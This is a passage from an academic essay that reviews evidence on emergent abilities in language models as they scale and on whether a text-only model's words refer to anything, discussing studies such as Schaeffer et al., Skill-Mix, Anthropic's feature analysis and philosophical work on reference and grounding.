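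Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens had to change to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scores, both all-or-nothing. Finally, they deliberately created a jump in small networks that recognised handwritten characters. These networks improved steadily with size, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

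Wei and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection. They noticed that on six tasks the loss was already improving at model sizes where the scores were still flat. But they also pointed out that many jumps occur on multiple-choice questions, where the answer isn't a long string. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from wrong to right. When they rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, its jumps disappeared.

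The Brier score, where lower is better, can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, points out that two models that ignore the question can get average scores of 1.5 and 0.75. If four options are right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Smooth early improvement may therefore only mean that a model has stopped being overconfident.

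Du and colleagues suggest comparing models by their training loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even when measured with continuous metrics. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the dispute, quotes their conclusion that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". As late as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The choice of metric explains the arithmetic cases well, and probably most of the others, but it hasn't explained every threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the emergent abilities reported so far appear to be mirages, and wrote that language models may still have emergent abilities.

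### Prediction

Even if the scoring causes the jumps, someone planning a model may still want to know when they will occur. In a Quanta article reprinted by Nautilus, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which scores will rise abruptly, or when. Wei replies in the same article that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. His point is a good reason to keep using the strict score, but it concerns what people need from a model rather than how the model works.

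*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a finding by Ganguli and colleagues that total loss falls predictably with scale while performance on individual tasks often changes abruptly. Researchers have since made some progress in predicting task performance. Lu and colleagues, whom Krakauer and colleagues cite, attribute many supposedly emergent abilities to one predictable improvement in how well larger models use examples in the prompt. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, cite work by Snell and colleagues in which further training brought out abilities that smaller models had seemed to lack.

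Whether an ability is predictable depends partly on what the forecaster knows. GPT-3's developers were wrong about what the Word in Context test required, but their mistake does not show that PaLM did something fundamentally new. A good theory of training could make every ability predictable without changing any model. An ability that came from an entirely new mechanism could also be predictable, just as anyone who knows the temperature can predict whether water will freeze.

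### What a smooth curve leaves open

The objection about scoring concerns the outputs, and different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. A model might add numbers either from remembered sums, which gives the right digit 60% of the time, or by the rule for carrying, which is always right. If larger models use the rule for a growing share of problems, accuracy climbs smoothly from 60% to 100%, and the curve doesn't show that the rule has completely replaced memory by the end.

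A smooth curve could be the sum of many jumps. Michaud and colleagues' "quanta" hypothesis is that a network learns skills as separate units. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, describes how this would produce smooth curves if a few skills were very common in text and most were rare. Larger models would have room for rarer skills, and each new skill would lower the total loss only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues call the idea interesting and worth more study.

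Krakauer and colleagues argue that performance can jump without emergence. A program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last missing loop, after which it works perfectly, but nobody would call that jump emergent. To find out whether a larger model differs in kind from a smaller one, researchers have to look at its mechanisms.

### What emergence would require

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who study complex systems, think most writing on language models uses the word "emergence" too loosely. They reserve it for a reorganisation that makes a new, shorter description of a system possible. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass without tracking molecules, because fluid dynamics leaves out details that don't matter to the flow. The change need not be abrupt, but the new description must be simpler than an account of the parts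 and still predict what the system will do.

They list five signs of emergence, and expect at least some of them in any real case. The system may reorganise as it gets larger, or undergo a rapid transition. It may use compressed representations of its input, or discover a small "alphabet" of patterns from which it can build many others. What it learns on one task may also help it with others.

Language models are a difficult case for claims of emergence. A quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure, though it is made only of silicon and oxygen atoms and nobody teaches them to do this. A language model, by contrast, has billions of separately adjusted parameters and learns from text that is already full of facts and rules. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the more information about the world language contains, the weaker the claim of emergence becomes, since the model may simply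 have absorbed that information. This creates a tension within the argument from scale, which assumes that text carries rich traces of meaning, because the richer those traces are, the less a model has to add to use them.

Krakauer and colleagues' best candidate in language models is the network that learned Othello, which formed a compressed representation of the board. They note that this representation might be a large collection of rules of thumb, and they say the evidence that it controls the network's moves is weak. That seems too harsh, since Li and colleagues could change the network's predictions by editing the representation. Krakauer and colleagues also correctly note that this case has nothing to do with scale, because the representation formed without anyone having to enlarge the network.

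Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is capable, but it cannot adapt its method for square roots to a new kind of problem. They take intelligence to mean solving a broad range of problems with a few adaptable ideas, as physicists do when they apply the inverse square law to gravity, electricity and sound. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less" and capability as doing "more with more", and say that language models have at best shown emergent capability. They also describe a task in which monkeys and people can both learn to form the same pattern of brain activity by trial and error, but people can also learn it within minutes from spoken instructions. They know of no language model that has shown anything equivalent.

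About a year later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. Krakauer and colleagues had written that a gifted mathematician is not just a vast collection of calculators, and finding that proof took more than calculation. The proof makes it harder to deny that such models can do creative intellectual work. But Krakauer and colleagues' definition is about doing more with less machinery, and a proof does not show how much was used to find it.

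### Combining skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, offer a mathematical argument that larger models must do more than repeat what they have seen. They start from a formula that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted to their Chinchilla models:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula uses natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. The 1.61 is the part of the loss that no model can avoid. With 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the loss is 2.11. Increasing both tenfold lowers it to 1.86. The total falls by only 12%, but the avoidable part halves, from 0.50 to 0.25.

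Arora and Goyal argue that failures of understanding lie in this avoidable part of the loss. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of 0.5 when asked who feared violence has one bit more loss than a person would.

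The rest of the argument assumes that understanding any passage takes several skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or knowing what permits are, and that skills occur together at random. If a model fails on only a small share of passages, there cannot be many skills for which it fails most of the passages, so it must be fairly good at most skills. Suppose the passages are joined in pairs, and a pair counts as a failure if the model fails on either half. Pairing at most doubles the failure rate. Halving the avoidable loss cancels the doubling, so the larger model does at least as well on pairs of skills as the smaller one did on single skills. A further tenfold increase extends this result to sets of four skills, and another extends it to sets of eight.

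Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10,000 basic skills and a model that is good at individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens. The number of sets of eight skills is about 10,000⁸ / 8!, or 2.5 × 10²⁷.

| Training tokens | Skills the model can combine | Possible combinations | Combinations per training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 1 | 10⁴ | 0.000001 |
| 10¹¹ | 2 | 5 × 10⁷ | 0.0005 |
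| 10¹² | 4 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | about 400 |
| 10¹³ | 8 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | about 250 trillion |

A model's training text could contain every pair of skills many times, but not every set of eight. Even if each of the 10¹³ tokens began a passage that used 20 skills, and so included 125,970 sets of eight, the text would contain at most one in every 2 billion possible sets. A model that handles most sets of eight cannot have memorised them.

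The counting is convincing, but the theory does not explain how a model succeeds with new combinations of skills. The formula describes the loss on new text, and if skills mix at random, nearly every new passage contains a combination that the model has never seen. A low loss on new text therefore already includes success with new combinations. Arora and Goyal take that success from the formula and work out what it implies. They also do not specify what combining skills consists of, and their guarantee covers only text of the kind the model trained on. The theory predicts gradual improvement, which they call "slow emergence", so it does not support the idea of a sudden jump.

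In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test. They listed 101 skills that appear on Wikipedia, such as metaphor and forms of argument, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picked a topic and a set number of skills at random, and a chatbot had to write a few sentences on the topic using all of those skills. With five skills, there are about 8 billion possible assignments. Most models struggled with three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. In one answer, a duellist declares victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground", which uses both metaphor and everyday physics. From how often the skills and topics occur in ordinary text, Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers used a combination absent from its training text.

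This is good evidence against the idea that GPT-4 only recombined stored phrases, but weaker evidence about size. The models also differed in their training text and in how their developers had tuned them, and language models, including GPT-4, did most of the grading. Smaller models can also learn some of this ability to combine skills from examples. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), researchers further trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. More than 15% of the answers then got full marks on five-skill assignments drawn from the skills and topics in the training examples. On assignments drawn from the full list, only about 6% did, below the 11% that the researchers took as a sign of novel text. Training on examples therefore gave the smaller models some, but not all, of the benefit of greater size.

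### One set of concepts for several languages

For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked directly for mechanisms shared across languages. They broke down the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable. When the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active each time, along with others specific to the language. Replacing the feature for opposites with one for synonyms changed the answers to synonyms in all three languages.

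The researchers then compared which features became active for a paragraph and for its translations. Features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language, but many in the middle layers were shared by several. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller Anthropic model. The difference was especially clear for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese, where shared letters or spellings can't explain the overlap.

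This is the most direct evidence that larger models organise meaning differently. A model that stores a fact once and uses it in three languages is doing more with less, in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. But the comparison involves only two models, so it can't show whether sharing grows gradually or begins at some threshold. The smaller model also shared features, so the difference is one of degree. Anthropic has not published the models' sizes, and the larger one may also have learned from more text in other languages. Krakauer and colleagues quote another passage of the same study, on the "massive complexity underlying the model's responses", as evidence that nobody yet has a short description of the whole model.

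### Who did what to whom

Griffiths and Musolesi compared more model sizes. They studied semantic roles, such as who performed an action (the agent), when, or where. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", a system has to pick out "the dog". They trained four small transformers, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters excluding those that store the vocabulary, on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Then they froze each transformer's layers and trained only a simple output stage and the vectors for individual tokens. They scored how well the chosen words overlapped with the correct ones, from 0 to 100.

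The smallest model scored 36.4 and the largest 44.7, while networks with random weights scored between 24 and 26. All four models had therefore learned something useful about roles by predicting text, and the amount grew gradually with size. However, some of the advantage came from the adjustable token vectors. With nearly all of these frozen as well, the largest model beat random weights by 3.6 points and the next largest by 2.7, while the two smallest had no reliable advantage.

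Griffiths and Musolesi also found individual units that were especially active for agents, and silenced those units. They repeated this in two existing model families, GPT-2 and Pythia.

| Model | Parameters | Change in score for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | −8.3 |
| Pythia | 160 million | −1.5 |
| Pythia | 410 million | +0.5 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | −0.8 |

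Silencing randomly chosen units made almost no difference, so the smaller models relied on a few specialised units to identify agents, while the larger ones did not. Models of all sizes could identify agents, but the mechanism changed with size, which test scores alone would not have shown.

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models spread the information over more of the network. Their other results support this less clearly. Units for time showed the opposite trend in GPT-2, where silencing them lowered the score by 0.5 points in the smaller model and 3.9 in the larger. The number of layer components that accounted for 80% of the effect on agents rose from 2.3 in the smallest network to 21.3 in the larger GPT-2, but those networks have 4 and 48 components, so the share fell from 58% to 44%. In their own four models, silencing the agent units seemed to raise the largest one's score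 by 14.4 points, but that figure comes from a single run. The largest model in the study has 410 million parameters, and DeepSeek's larger one has nearly 4,000 times as many.

### Grammar, meaning and impossible languages

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) makes a stronger claim, that larger models shift from grammar to meaning. The study tests models on "impossible languages", artificial languages that break constraints all human languages seem to obey. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models would learn these as easily as real languages, and so reveal little about human language. Kallini and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-2 learned them less well than real languages. Jia, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

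The researchers changed the order of the words or word endings in about 10 million words of English and trained each model further on the result. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The table shows the increase in perplexity over unaltered text.

| Change to each sentence | GPT-2, 117 million | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
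|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every second token moved to the end | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Order reversed after a marker | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb ending placed four words later | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues explain the pattern by "semantic coherence", or how easily a language's structure conveys meaning. They count the meaning as complete when a fixed rule reorders the words, because the reordering can be undone, but not when the words are shuffled randomly, because a shuffle can turn "The earth revolves around the sun" into "The sun revolves around the earth". On their account, larger models can handle every fixed rule because they have come to rely on meaning instead of grammar.

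The largest differences in the table are between GPT-2 and the other models, which differ from it in amount of training text as well as size. According to the study, GPT-2 learned from at most 3 billion tokens, Llama from 9 trillion and Qwen from 18 trillion. The fairest comparison is within the Qwen family, where every model had the same amount of training text. The gaps shrank there too, but only modestly for a model 28 times as large.

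Jia and colleagues also assigned each language a label for semantic coherence based on whether its rule is reversible, rather than measuring coherence. A model that got better at learning arbitrary rules of order would produce the same shrinking gaps without relying more on meaning. For the random shuffle, however, the gap grew from 33.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 39.3% in the largest. No model can predict a random order, so this gap measures how much a model gains from predictable word order. The larger model gained more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had stopped depending on grammar.

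Jia and colleagues also switched off one layer at a time, or added noise to it, and found that this generally did less damage in larger models. But a single layer is a smaller part of a deeper network, and they measured damage as the absolute change in perplexity, which was about 23 for GPT-2 and about 2.5 for the largest Qwen model before any layer was changed. Their experiments show that larger models adapt more easily to unnatural word orders, but not that meaning is the reason. Jia and colleagues leave open whether the models truly understand meaning.

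### Which tests larger models pass

Sudden jumps in ability are the weakest evidence that larger models differ in kind from smaller ones. The way tests were scored explains the best-known jumps, and the thresholds that remain depend on training loss, which a smaller model can also lower by training on more text. Unpredictability is better evidence, since experts did fail to foresee what larger models would do, but this evidence will weaken as forecasting improves.

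The evidence for new mechanisms is stronger, but no experiment has found a mechanism for handling meaning that exists only above a certain size. Larger models share more features between languages, and they identify agents without the specialised units that smaller ones need. So far, these look like differences of degree or rearrangements of what small models already do.

The test that matters most for understanding is whether we can explain a network's behavior at a new level of description, and the clearest success is in a small network. Researchers can explain many of the Othello network's moves by the position on its internal board, without mentioning its weights. For large language models, they have comparable explanations of particular abilities, such as finding opposites in three languages, but not of a whole model.

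On present evidence, therefore, size mainly increases how much of the world a model can represent and how many parts of that world it can combine, and does not seem to make the difference in kind. A small network can acquire an internal model of a simple world if its training rewards one. The world people write about is far more complicated, and a network needs many more parameters and much more text to represent even a modest part of it.

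## Whether a model's words refer to anything

A language model's internal structure can match part of the world without being about it, just as a stain on a wall might happen to match the coast of Norway. So even a language model with a lot of internal structure may use words that refer to nothing, whereas "Paris" in ordinary conversation refers to a city.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described this difficulty in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. Suppose a learner who knows no language gets a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains characters only with more characters, so the learner never finds out that one of them means "horse". Harnad asked how symbols that a system handles only by their shapes could be about things in the world unless an outsider interprets them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply the question to language models in *The Vector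 Grounding Problem*. These models calculate with vectors instead of symbols, but it isn't obvious how that would solve the problem.

Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols with the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one representation with another. A camera also gives a computer only numbers, and something still has to make those numbers refer to a horse. They make the same objection to other things researchers call grounding, such as linking a model to a database or reaching a common understanding with a user. They are looking for referential grounding, which is whatever connects a representation with the thing it represents.

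### Relations and reshuffling

An older form of the worry comes from logic. Four villages around a lake, each joined by road to the next, can illustrate it. A learner has read that Ard is next to Bel, Bel to Cor, Cor to Dun and Dun to Ard, and now gets a map without names. Of the 24 ways to put the four names on the map, 4 × 2 = 8 fit the text, because Ard could be any of the four villages, Bel must be one of Ard's two neighbours, and the other names then follow. Moving all the names one place round the lake, or reversing their order, keeps every sentence true.

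Now suppose the text also gives the lengths of the roads. It is 1 km from Ard to Bel, 2 km from Bel to Cor, 3 km from Cor to Dun and 4 km from Dun back to Ard. Ard must be where the shortest and longest roads meet, and Bel at the other end of the shortest, so only one labelling fits. The learner has found all four villages without anyone pointing to them.

| What the learner has to go on | Labellings that fit |
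|---|---|
| Four names | 24 |
| Which villages are neighbours | 8 |
| Which villages are neighbours, and which one is Ard | 2 |
| Which villages are neighbours, and how long the roads are | 1 |
| The same, but without knowing what "next to" and "km" mean | 24 |

A real vocabulary is more like the network with road lengths, since few pairs of words have exactly the same relations to all the others. But a model that learns from text alone is in the situation in the last row, because it has to learn the words for relations too. Suppose we swap two names, so that "Bel" refers to Cor and "Cor" refers to Bel. "Ard is 1 km from Bel" is now false, unless "1 km from" also changes its meaning to "would be 1 km from if those two villages changed places". With both changes, every sentence in the text is as true as before.

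In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman challenged Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that if any relation may count, any large enough collection of things has that structure. Hilary Putnam applied a similar argument to language in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He showed how to reinterpret English so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, while every sentence remains true or false as before.

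Putnam's argument applies to people as much as to models. So anyone who thinks that people's words refer must think that something besides the pattern of true sentences determines what those words refer to. David Lewis suggested that some things and relations are simply more natural than others, and that words refer to the more natural ones where they can. If he was right, naturalness helps determine what a model's words refer to as much as it does for a person's.

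Søgaard (2025) gives a related answer in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, arguing that Newman's objection does not apply to language models because their vectors are related by cosine, which is fixed in advance. This prevents anyone from inventing relations inside the model, but it doesn't determine which relation in the world the cosine corresponds to. Søgaard also requires the relations in a world model to be interpretable, such as distance in time or belonging to a kind. That excludes my strange sense of "1 km from", but only by relying on what people find natural.

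### Meaning without reference

One response is that meaning does not depend on reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the example of a postage stamp. Most stamps are small pieces of paper, but a country could make them of glass, make them larger than a house for very large parcels, or sell them as entries in an online account. People who know the word would accept all of these as stamps without ever having considered them, so the meaning can't be a list of referents. They know instead that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards were introduced, people could see that they would be able to buy stamps with them too.

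Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a word gets its meaning mainly from its conceptual role. They treat reference as an optional part of that role that matters only for some words. "Justice" has meaning although one can't point to it, and so does "perpetual motion machine", although none has ever existed. On this view, a text-only model lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like, but has many other parts. The computer scientist Christopher Manning also treated meaning as a matter of degree in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022). The word "shehnai", the name of an Indian wind instrument, means something to a person who has only read that it resembles an oboe, but a person who has held one knows more about what the word means.

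But the second person knows what an oboe is, and a text-only model has no such starting point. Piantadosi and Hill draw on Ned Block's version of the theory, but as Millière and Buckner point out, Block required conceptual roles to go beyond relations between words and connect sensory input with behavior. A text-only model has at most the part in between. Landgrebe and Smith go further in *Why machines do not understand* (2023), arguing that relations between words carry meaning for people only because people use words to talk about reality, and that in a machine the same relations are just syntax.

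Logical words are the best case for conceptual role theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who reject the theory for most words, accept that it may cover "and", whose meaning is arguably just the inferences it allows. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, dispute even this. An electronic circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 has the same pattern as "and", but the 1s may stand for truth, high voltage or a bright light. The pattern also doesn't distinguish "and" from "or", because if 0 stands for true and 1 for false, the same circuit outputs "true" whenever at least one input is true. Reshuffling is therefore a problem for logical words too, unless something settles which sentences count as asserted.

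### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Another response is that a word's history of use determines what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine that Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. Luke repeats the sentence in a text message. His message is false because it is about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. The name in his message refers to Peano because its history of use leads back to him. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, it would not be about anyone, because their pattern has no such history.

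The example follows work by Saul Kripke and Putnam in the 1970s, which led many philosophers to accept externalism, the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In Putnam's best-known case, a distant planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Their words would still have referred to different liquids, because each community had always used the word for the liquid around it. Speakers can also rely on experts to settle what a word refers to, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false by calling an elm a beech.

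Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text have this kind of history, whether or not the model has access to it. If so, the history can rule out the reshuffled labels around the lake, because "Ard" names the village that people have called Ard. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact. He learns to write normal messages. Most people would probably say that he could refer to Peano, although he has never perceived anything the messages describe.

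Izzy, however, has a human brain and presumably wants to communicate. Kripke thought that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be simple enough for a small child to have, and they leave open whether a model can have it. Millière and Buckner describe two ways a model's words could refer without it. Koch argues that developers build models to continue the usage in their training text, and that this can take the place of the intention. Pepp drops the requirement because people sometimes pass on a name without intending anything.

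Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), suggest that a model's text is meaningful in the way a library's books are, because it derives from what people wrote. They extend this to simple programs that choose each word based on the few before it. But models can also invent names, for instance for parts of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters, and these names have no earlier use that could determine what they refer to. Lederman and Mahowald respond that it may be right to attribute intentions to a model if this is the most workable explanation of its behavior.

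Søgaard objects that this makes reference too easy to borrow. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same historical connection to its training text as the best model. Mandelkern and Linzen don't treat reference as a measure of understanding, though this would be a good objection if they did. In their example, Luke's word refers to Peano although Luke knows almost nothing about him. If they are right, a model's words could refer without the model understanding much. The model's connection to the things its words refer to also runs entirely through other people's words, and Hayles speaks of a "fragility of reference".

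### Reference through selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference in a model's internal states rather than in its membership of a community. They combine two conditions from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. To represent a thing, a state must carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire, and must have the function of carrying that information. A history of selection gives the state this function, as evolution gave a state in a frog's brain the function of detecting flies.

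The first condition is fairly easy to meet. A model has had no contact with enriched uranium, but most people haven't either, and they know about it from others. The second is harder, because next-token prediction seems to select for states that track what people write, even when most writers repeat a myth.

Human ratings can change what training selects for. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe judges who compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one. Training then makes the chosen answer more likely and the other less likely, so a myth becomes less likely no matter how many writers repeat it. Internal states that help separate truth from myth persist because of how they relate to the facts, and so acquire the function of tracking facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction alone may also select for such states in limited domains.

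But judges can reward only what they believe or like, so training favours the myth if they share it and flattery if they prefer agreement. The states that training selects may therefore have the function of tracking approval, much as the frog's state might represent flies-or-bees. Approval coincides with truth where judges can check the facts reliably, so the argument is stronger for questions about capital cities than for disputed questions.

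Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, thinks that training on feedback mainly controls a model's output and leaves its core semantic abilities as they were, since earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. The selection theory can allow this, because it concerns why a state is there as well as what it does. Søgaard thinks this leads to absurdity. If a model were already so good that the training changed none of its weights, the files before and after training would be identical, but only the second would refer to anything. Defenders could reply that they accept the same result for animals. On their theory, an organ that formed by pure chance would not have the function of pumping blood, even if it were identical to a heart. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject the theory for brains as well.

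### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that kind of bat. Most people would still say that her statement was false, because her intention determined what "bat" meant, rather than her listeners' reasonable interpretation. What "Malik is quite tall" means likewise depends on whether the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds or with everyone.

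They extend the argument to all words, since any mark could mean anything and speakers need some connection to a particular set of conventions. The intentions can be implicit, and a speaker has one if a thought with the right content explains why they produced those words. This answers the objection that children don't think about conventions, but it makes the second half of the argument depend on what happens inside a model.

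That half of the argument is weaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever it means. This is true only of a token's initial vector, before attention adjusts it to the context. They also say that a model giving directions from Jackson Heights to New York University has no memories of either place, only of which tokens occur together. But experiments that probe and edit models' internal states have found some that represent where places are and affect the models' answers. Such states may not be thoughts, but the fact that a model was trained to predict tokens is not enough to show that.

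Their strongest argument also reshuffles meanings. Suppose a community speaks English*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings, and its texts have exactly the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights, and produce the same output, as one trained on ours. Nothing in the weights could therefore give the model's words their English meanings rather than their English* meanings. But the Twin Earth thought experiment already showed that two people can be alike inside while their words refer to different things. The argument therefore refutes the view that internal structure alone determines reference, but leaves open whether structure and history determine it together.

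Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute the usefulness of chatbots to "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. When a chatbot asked about flying mammals mentions "bats", readers take the word to mean the animal because only that meaning makes the answer relevant. This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why the sentence is so often true under that interpretation.

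### How the positions relate

Søgaard sorts the positions by what each attributes to a language model. In the table, "inner structure" means that words refer through an internal model that matches the world, and "outside history" means that they refer through the people who produced the text or trained the language model.

| Position | Relations between words | Reference through inner structure | Reference through outside history |
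|---|---|---|---|
| Only syntax | No | No | No |
| Conceptual role | Yes | No | No |
| Matching structure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borrowed reference | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reference for chatbots only | Yes | No | Only after feedback from people |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes | Yes |

He thinks the first two positions differ less than they seem to. Current models are good at drawing inferences from sentences, so whether to call this syntax is largely a choice of words. He holds that different words can refer in different ways. A colour word might get its referent mainly from its place in a structure that matches the colours, while a name such as "James" depends on someone having given it to a person. The lake example supports this combination, because only one labelling fits the road lengths once the words for relations have their usual meanings, and history could give them those meanings.

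Søgaard classifies Coelho Mollo and Millière too narrowly, as holding that only chatbots' words can refer. They also argue that training on prediction alone can sometimes be enough. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers in the field were about evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Matching one model with another

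Words can be matched with things by structure only if the structure is asymmetrical enough to leave few possible ways of matching them. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested something close to this with models that turn a passage of text into a single vector. Different models give the same passage unrelated vectors. The researchers took a million passages for one model and a million different ones for another, and trained a network to translate between the two kinds of vector without any matching pairs.

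The network's translations had to pass as genuine vectors of the target model when a second network judged them. Translating a vector and then translating it back had to give roughly the original. The similarities between passages also had to survive translation, as the road lengths do on the map. For two models called Granite and GTR, the average cosine between vectors for the same passage was −0.03 before translation and 0.80 after it. In 99% of cases, the translated vector was closer to the right passage's vector than to the vector of any of the 8,191 other passages. This figure ranged from 82% to 100% across the 20 combinations in the main test.

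A few pairs of models were already similar enough to match almost perfectly without translation, so the evidence comes from the other pairs. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues used the best of several attempts. The models were trained on encyclopedia passages, and when they were tested on patient records, the score for one combination fell from 84% to 1%. Still, the successes are hard to explain unless separately trained models arrange texts in much the same way, and that arrangement has few symmetries that would let texts be matched with the wrong counterparts.

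These models all learned from text, so their agreement might reflect only how people write. Comparing text models with image models is more relevant to reference. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that different kinds of models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. They gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to image models, then checked how often two items that were neighbours in one model were also neighbours in the other. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

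Søgaard cites other studies in which a simple linear mapping connects the vectors of language models with those of image models. He calls the reference this supports "weak", because the mapping connects words with another representation of the world and not with the world itself. The match makes some reshufflings of what words refer to much less plausible. An image model's similarities depend on the light that real cats and cherries reflect, so an interpretation that swapped the two would have to ignore a fairly good fit between the models. Someone could use that fit to connect a language model's words with pictures, but it may play no part in how the model uses those words. Søgaard replies that it does, since models whose structure matches other languages or knowledge bases more closely also tend to perform better.

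### What "grounding" means in an experiment

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, report that grounding can arise in a model trained only to predict the next token. They used transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes on what was happening. Every word had two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model was given no link between "book" in a note and "book" in a child's sentence.

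The researchers then measured how surprising a spoken word was after a note that mentioned the same thing, compared with a note that mentioned something else:

gain = log₂ [p(spoken "book" | note with "book") / p(spoken "book" | note with "toy")]

If the matching note raised the probability of "book" from 0.02 to 0.16, the gain would be 3 bits. The researchers averaged this gain over 100 nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as mismatches, and they define grounding as a positive average. The average was positive in transformers, and how often the tokens occurred together could not fully explain its size. The connection formed mostly in the middle layers, where certain attention heads carried information from the note to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. An older kind of network, the LSTM, did not develop this connection, probably because it compresses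 everything it has read into one running summary and can't retrieve a particular earlier token.

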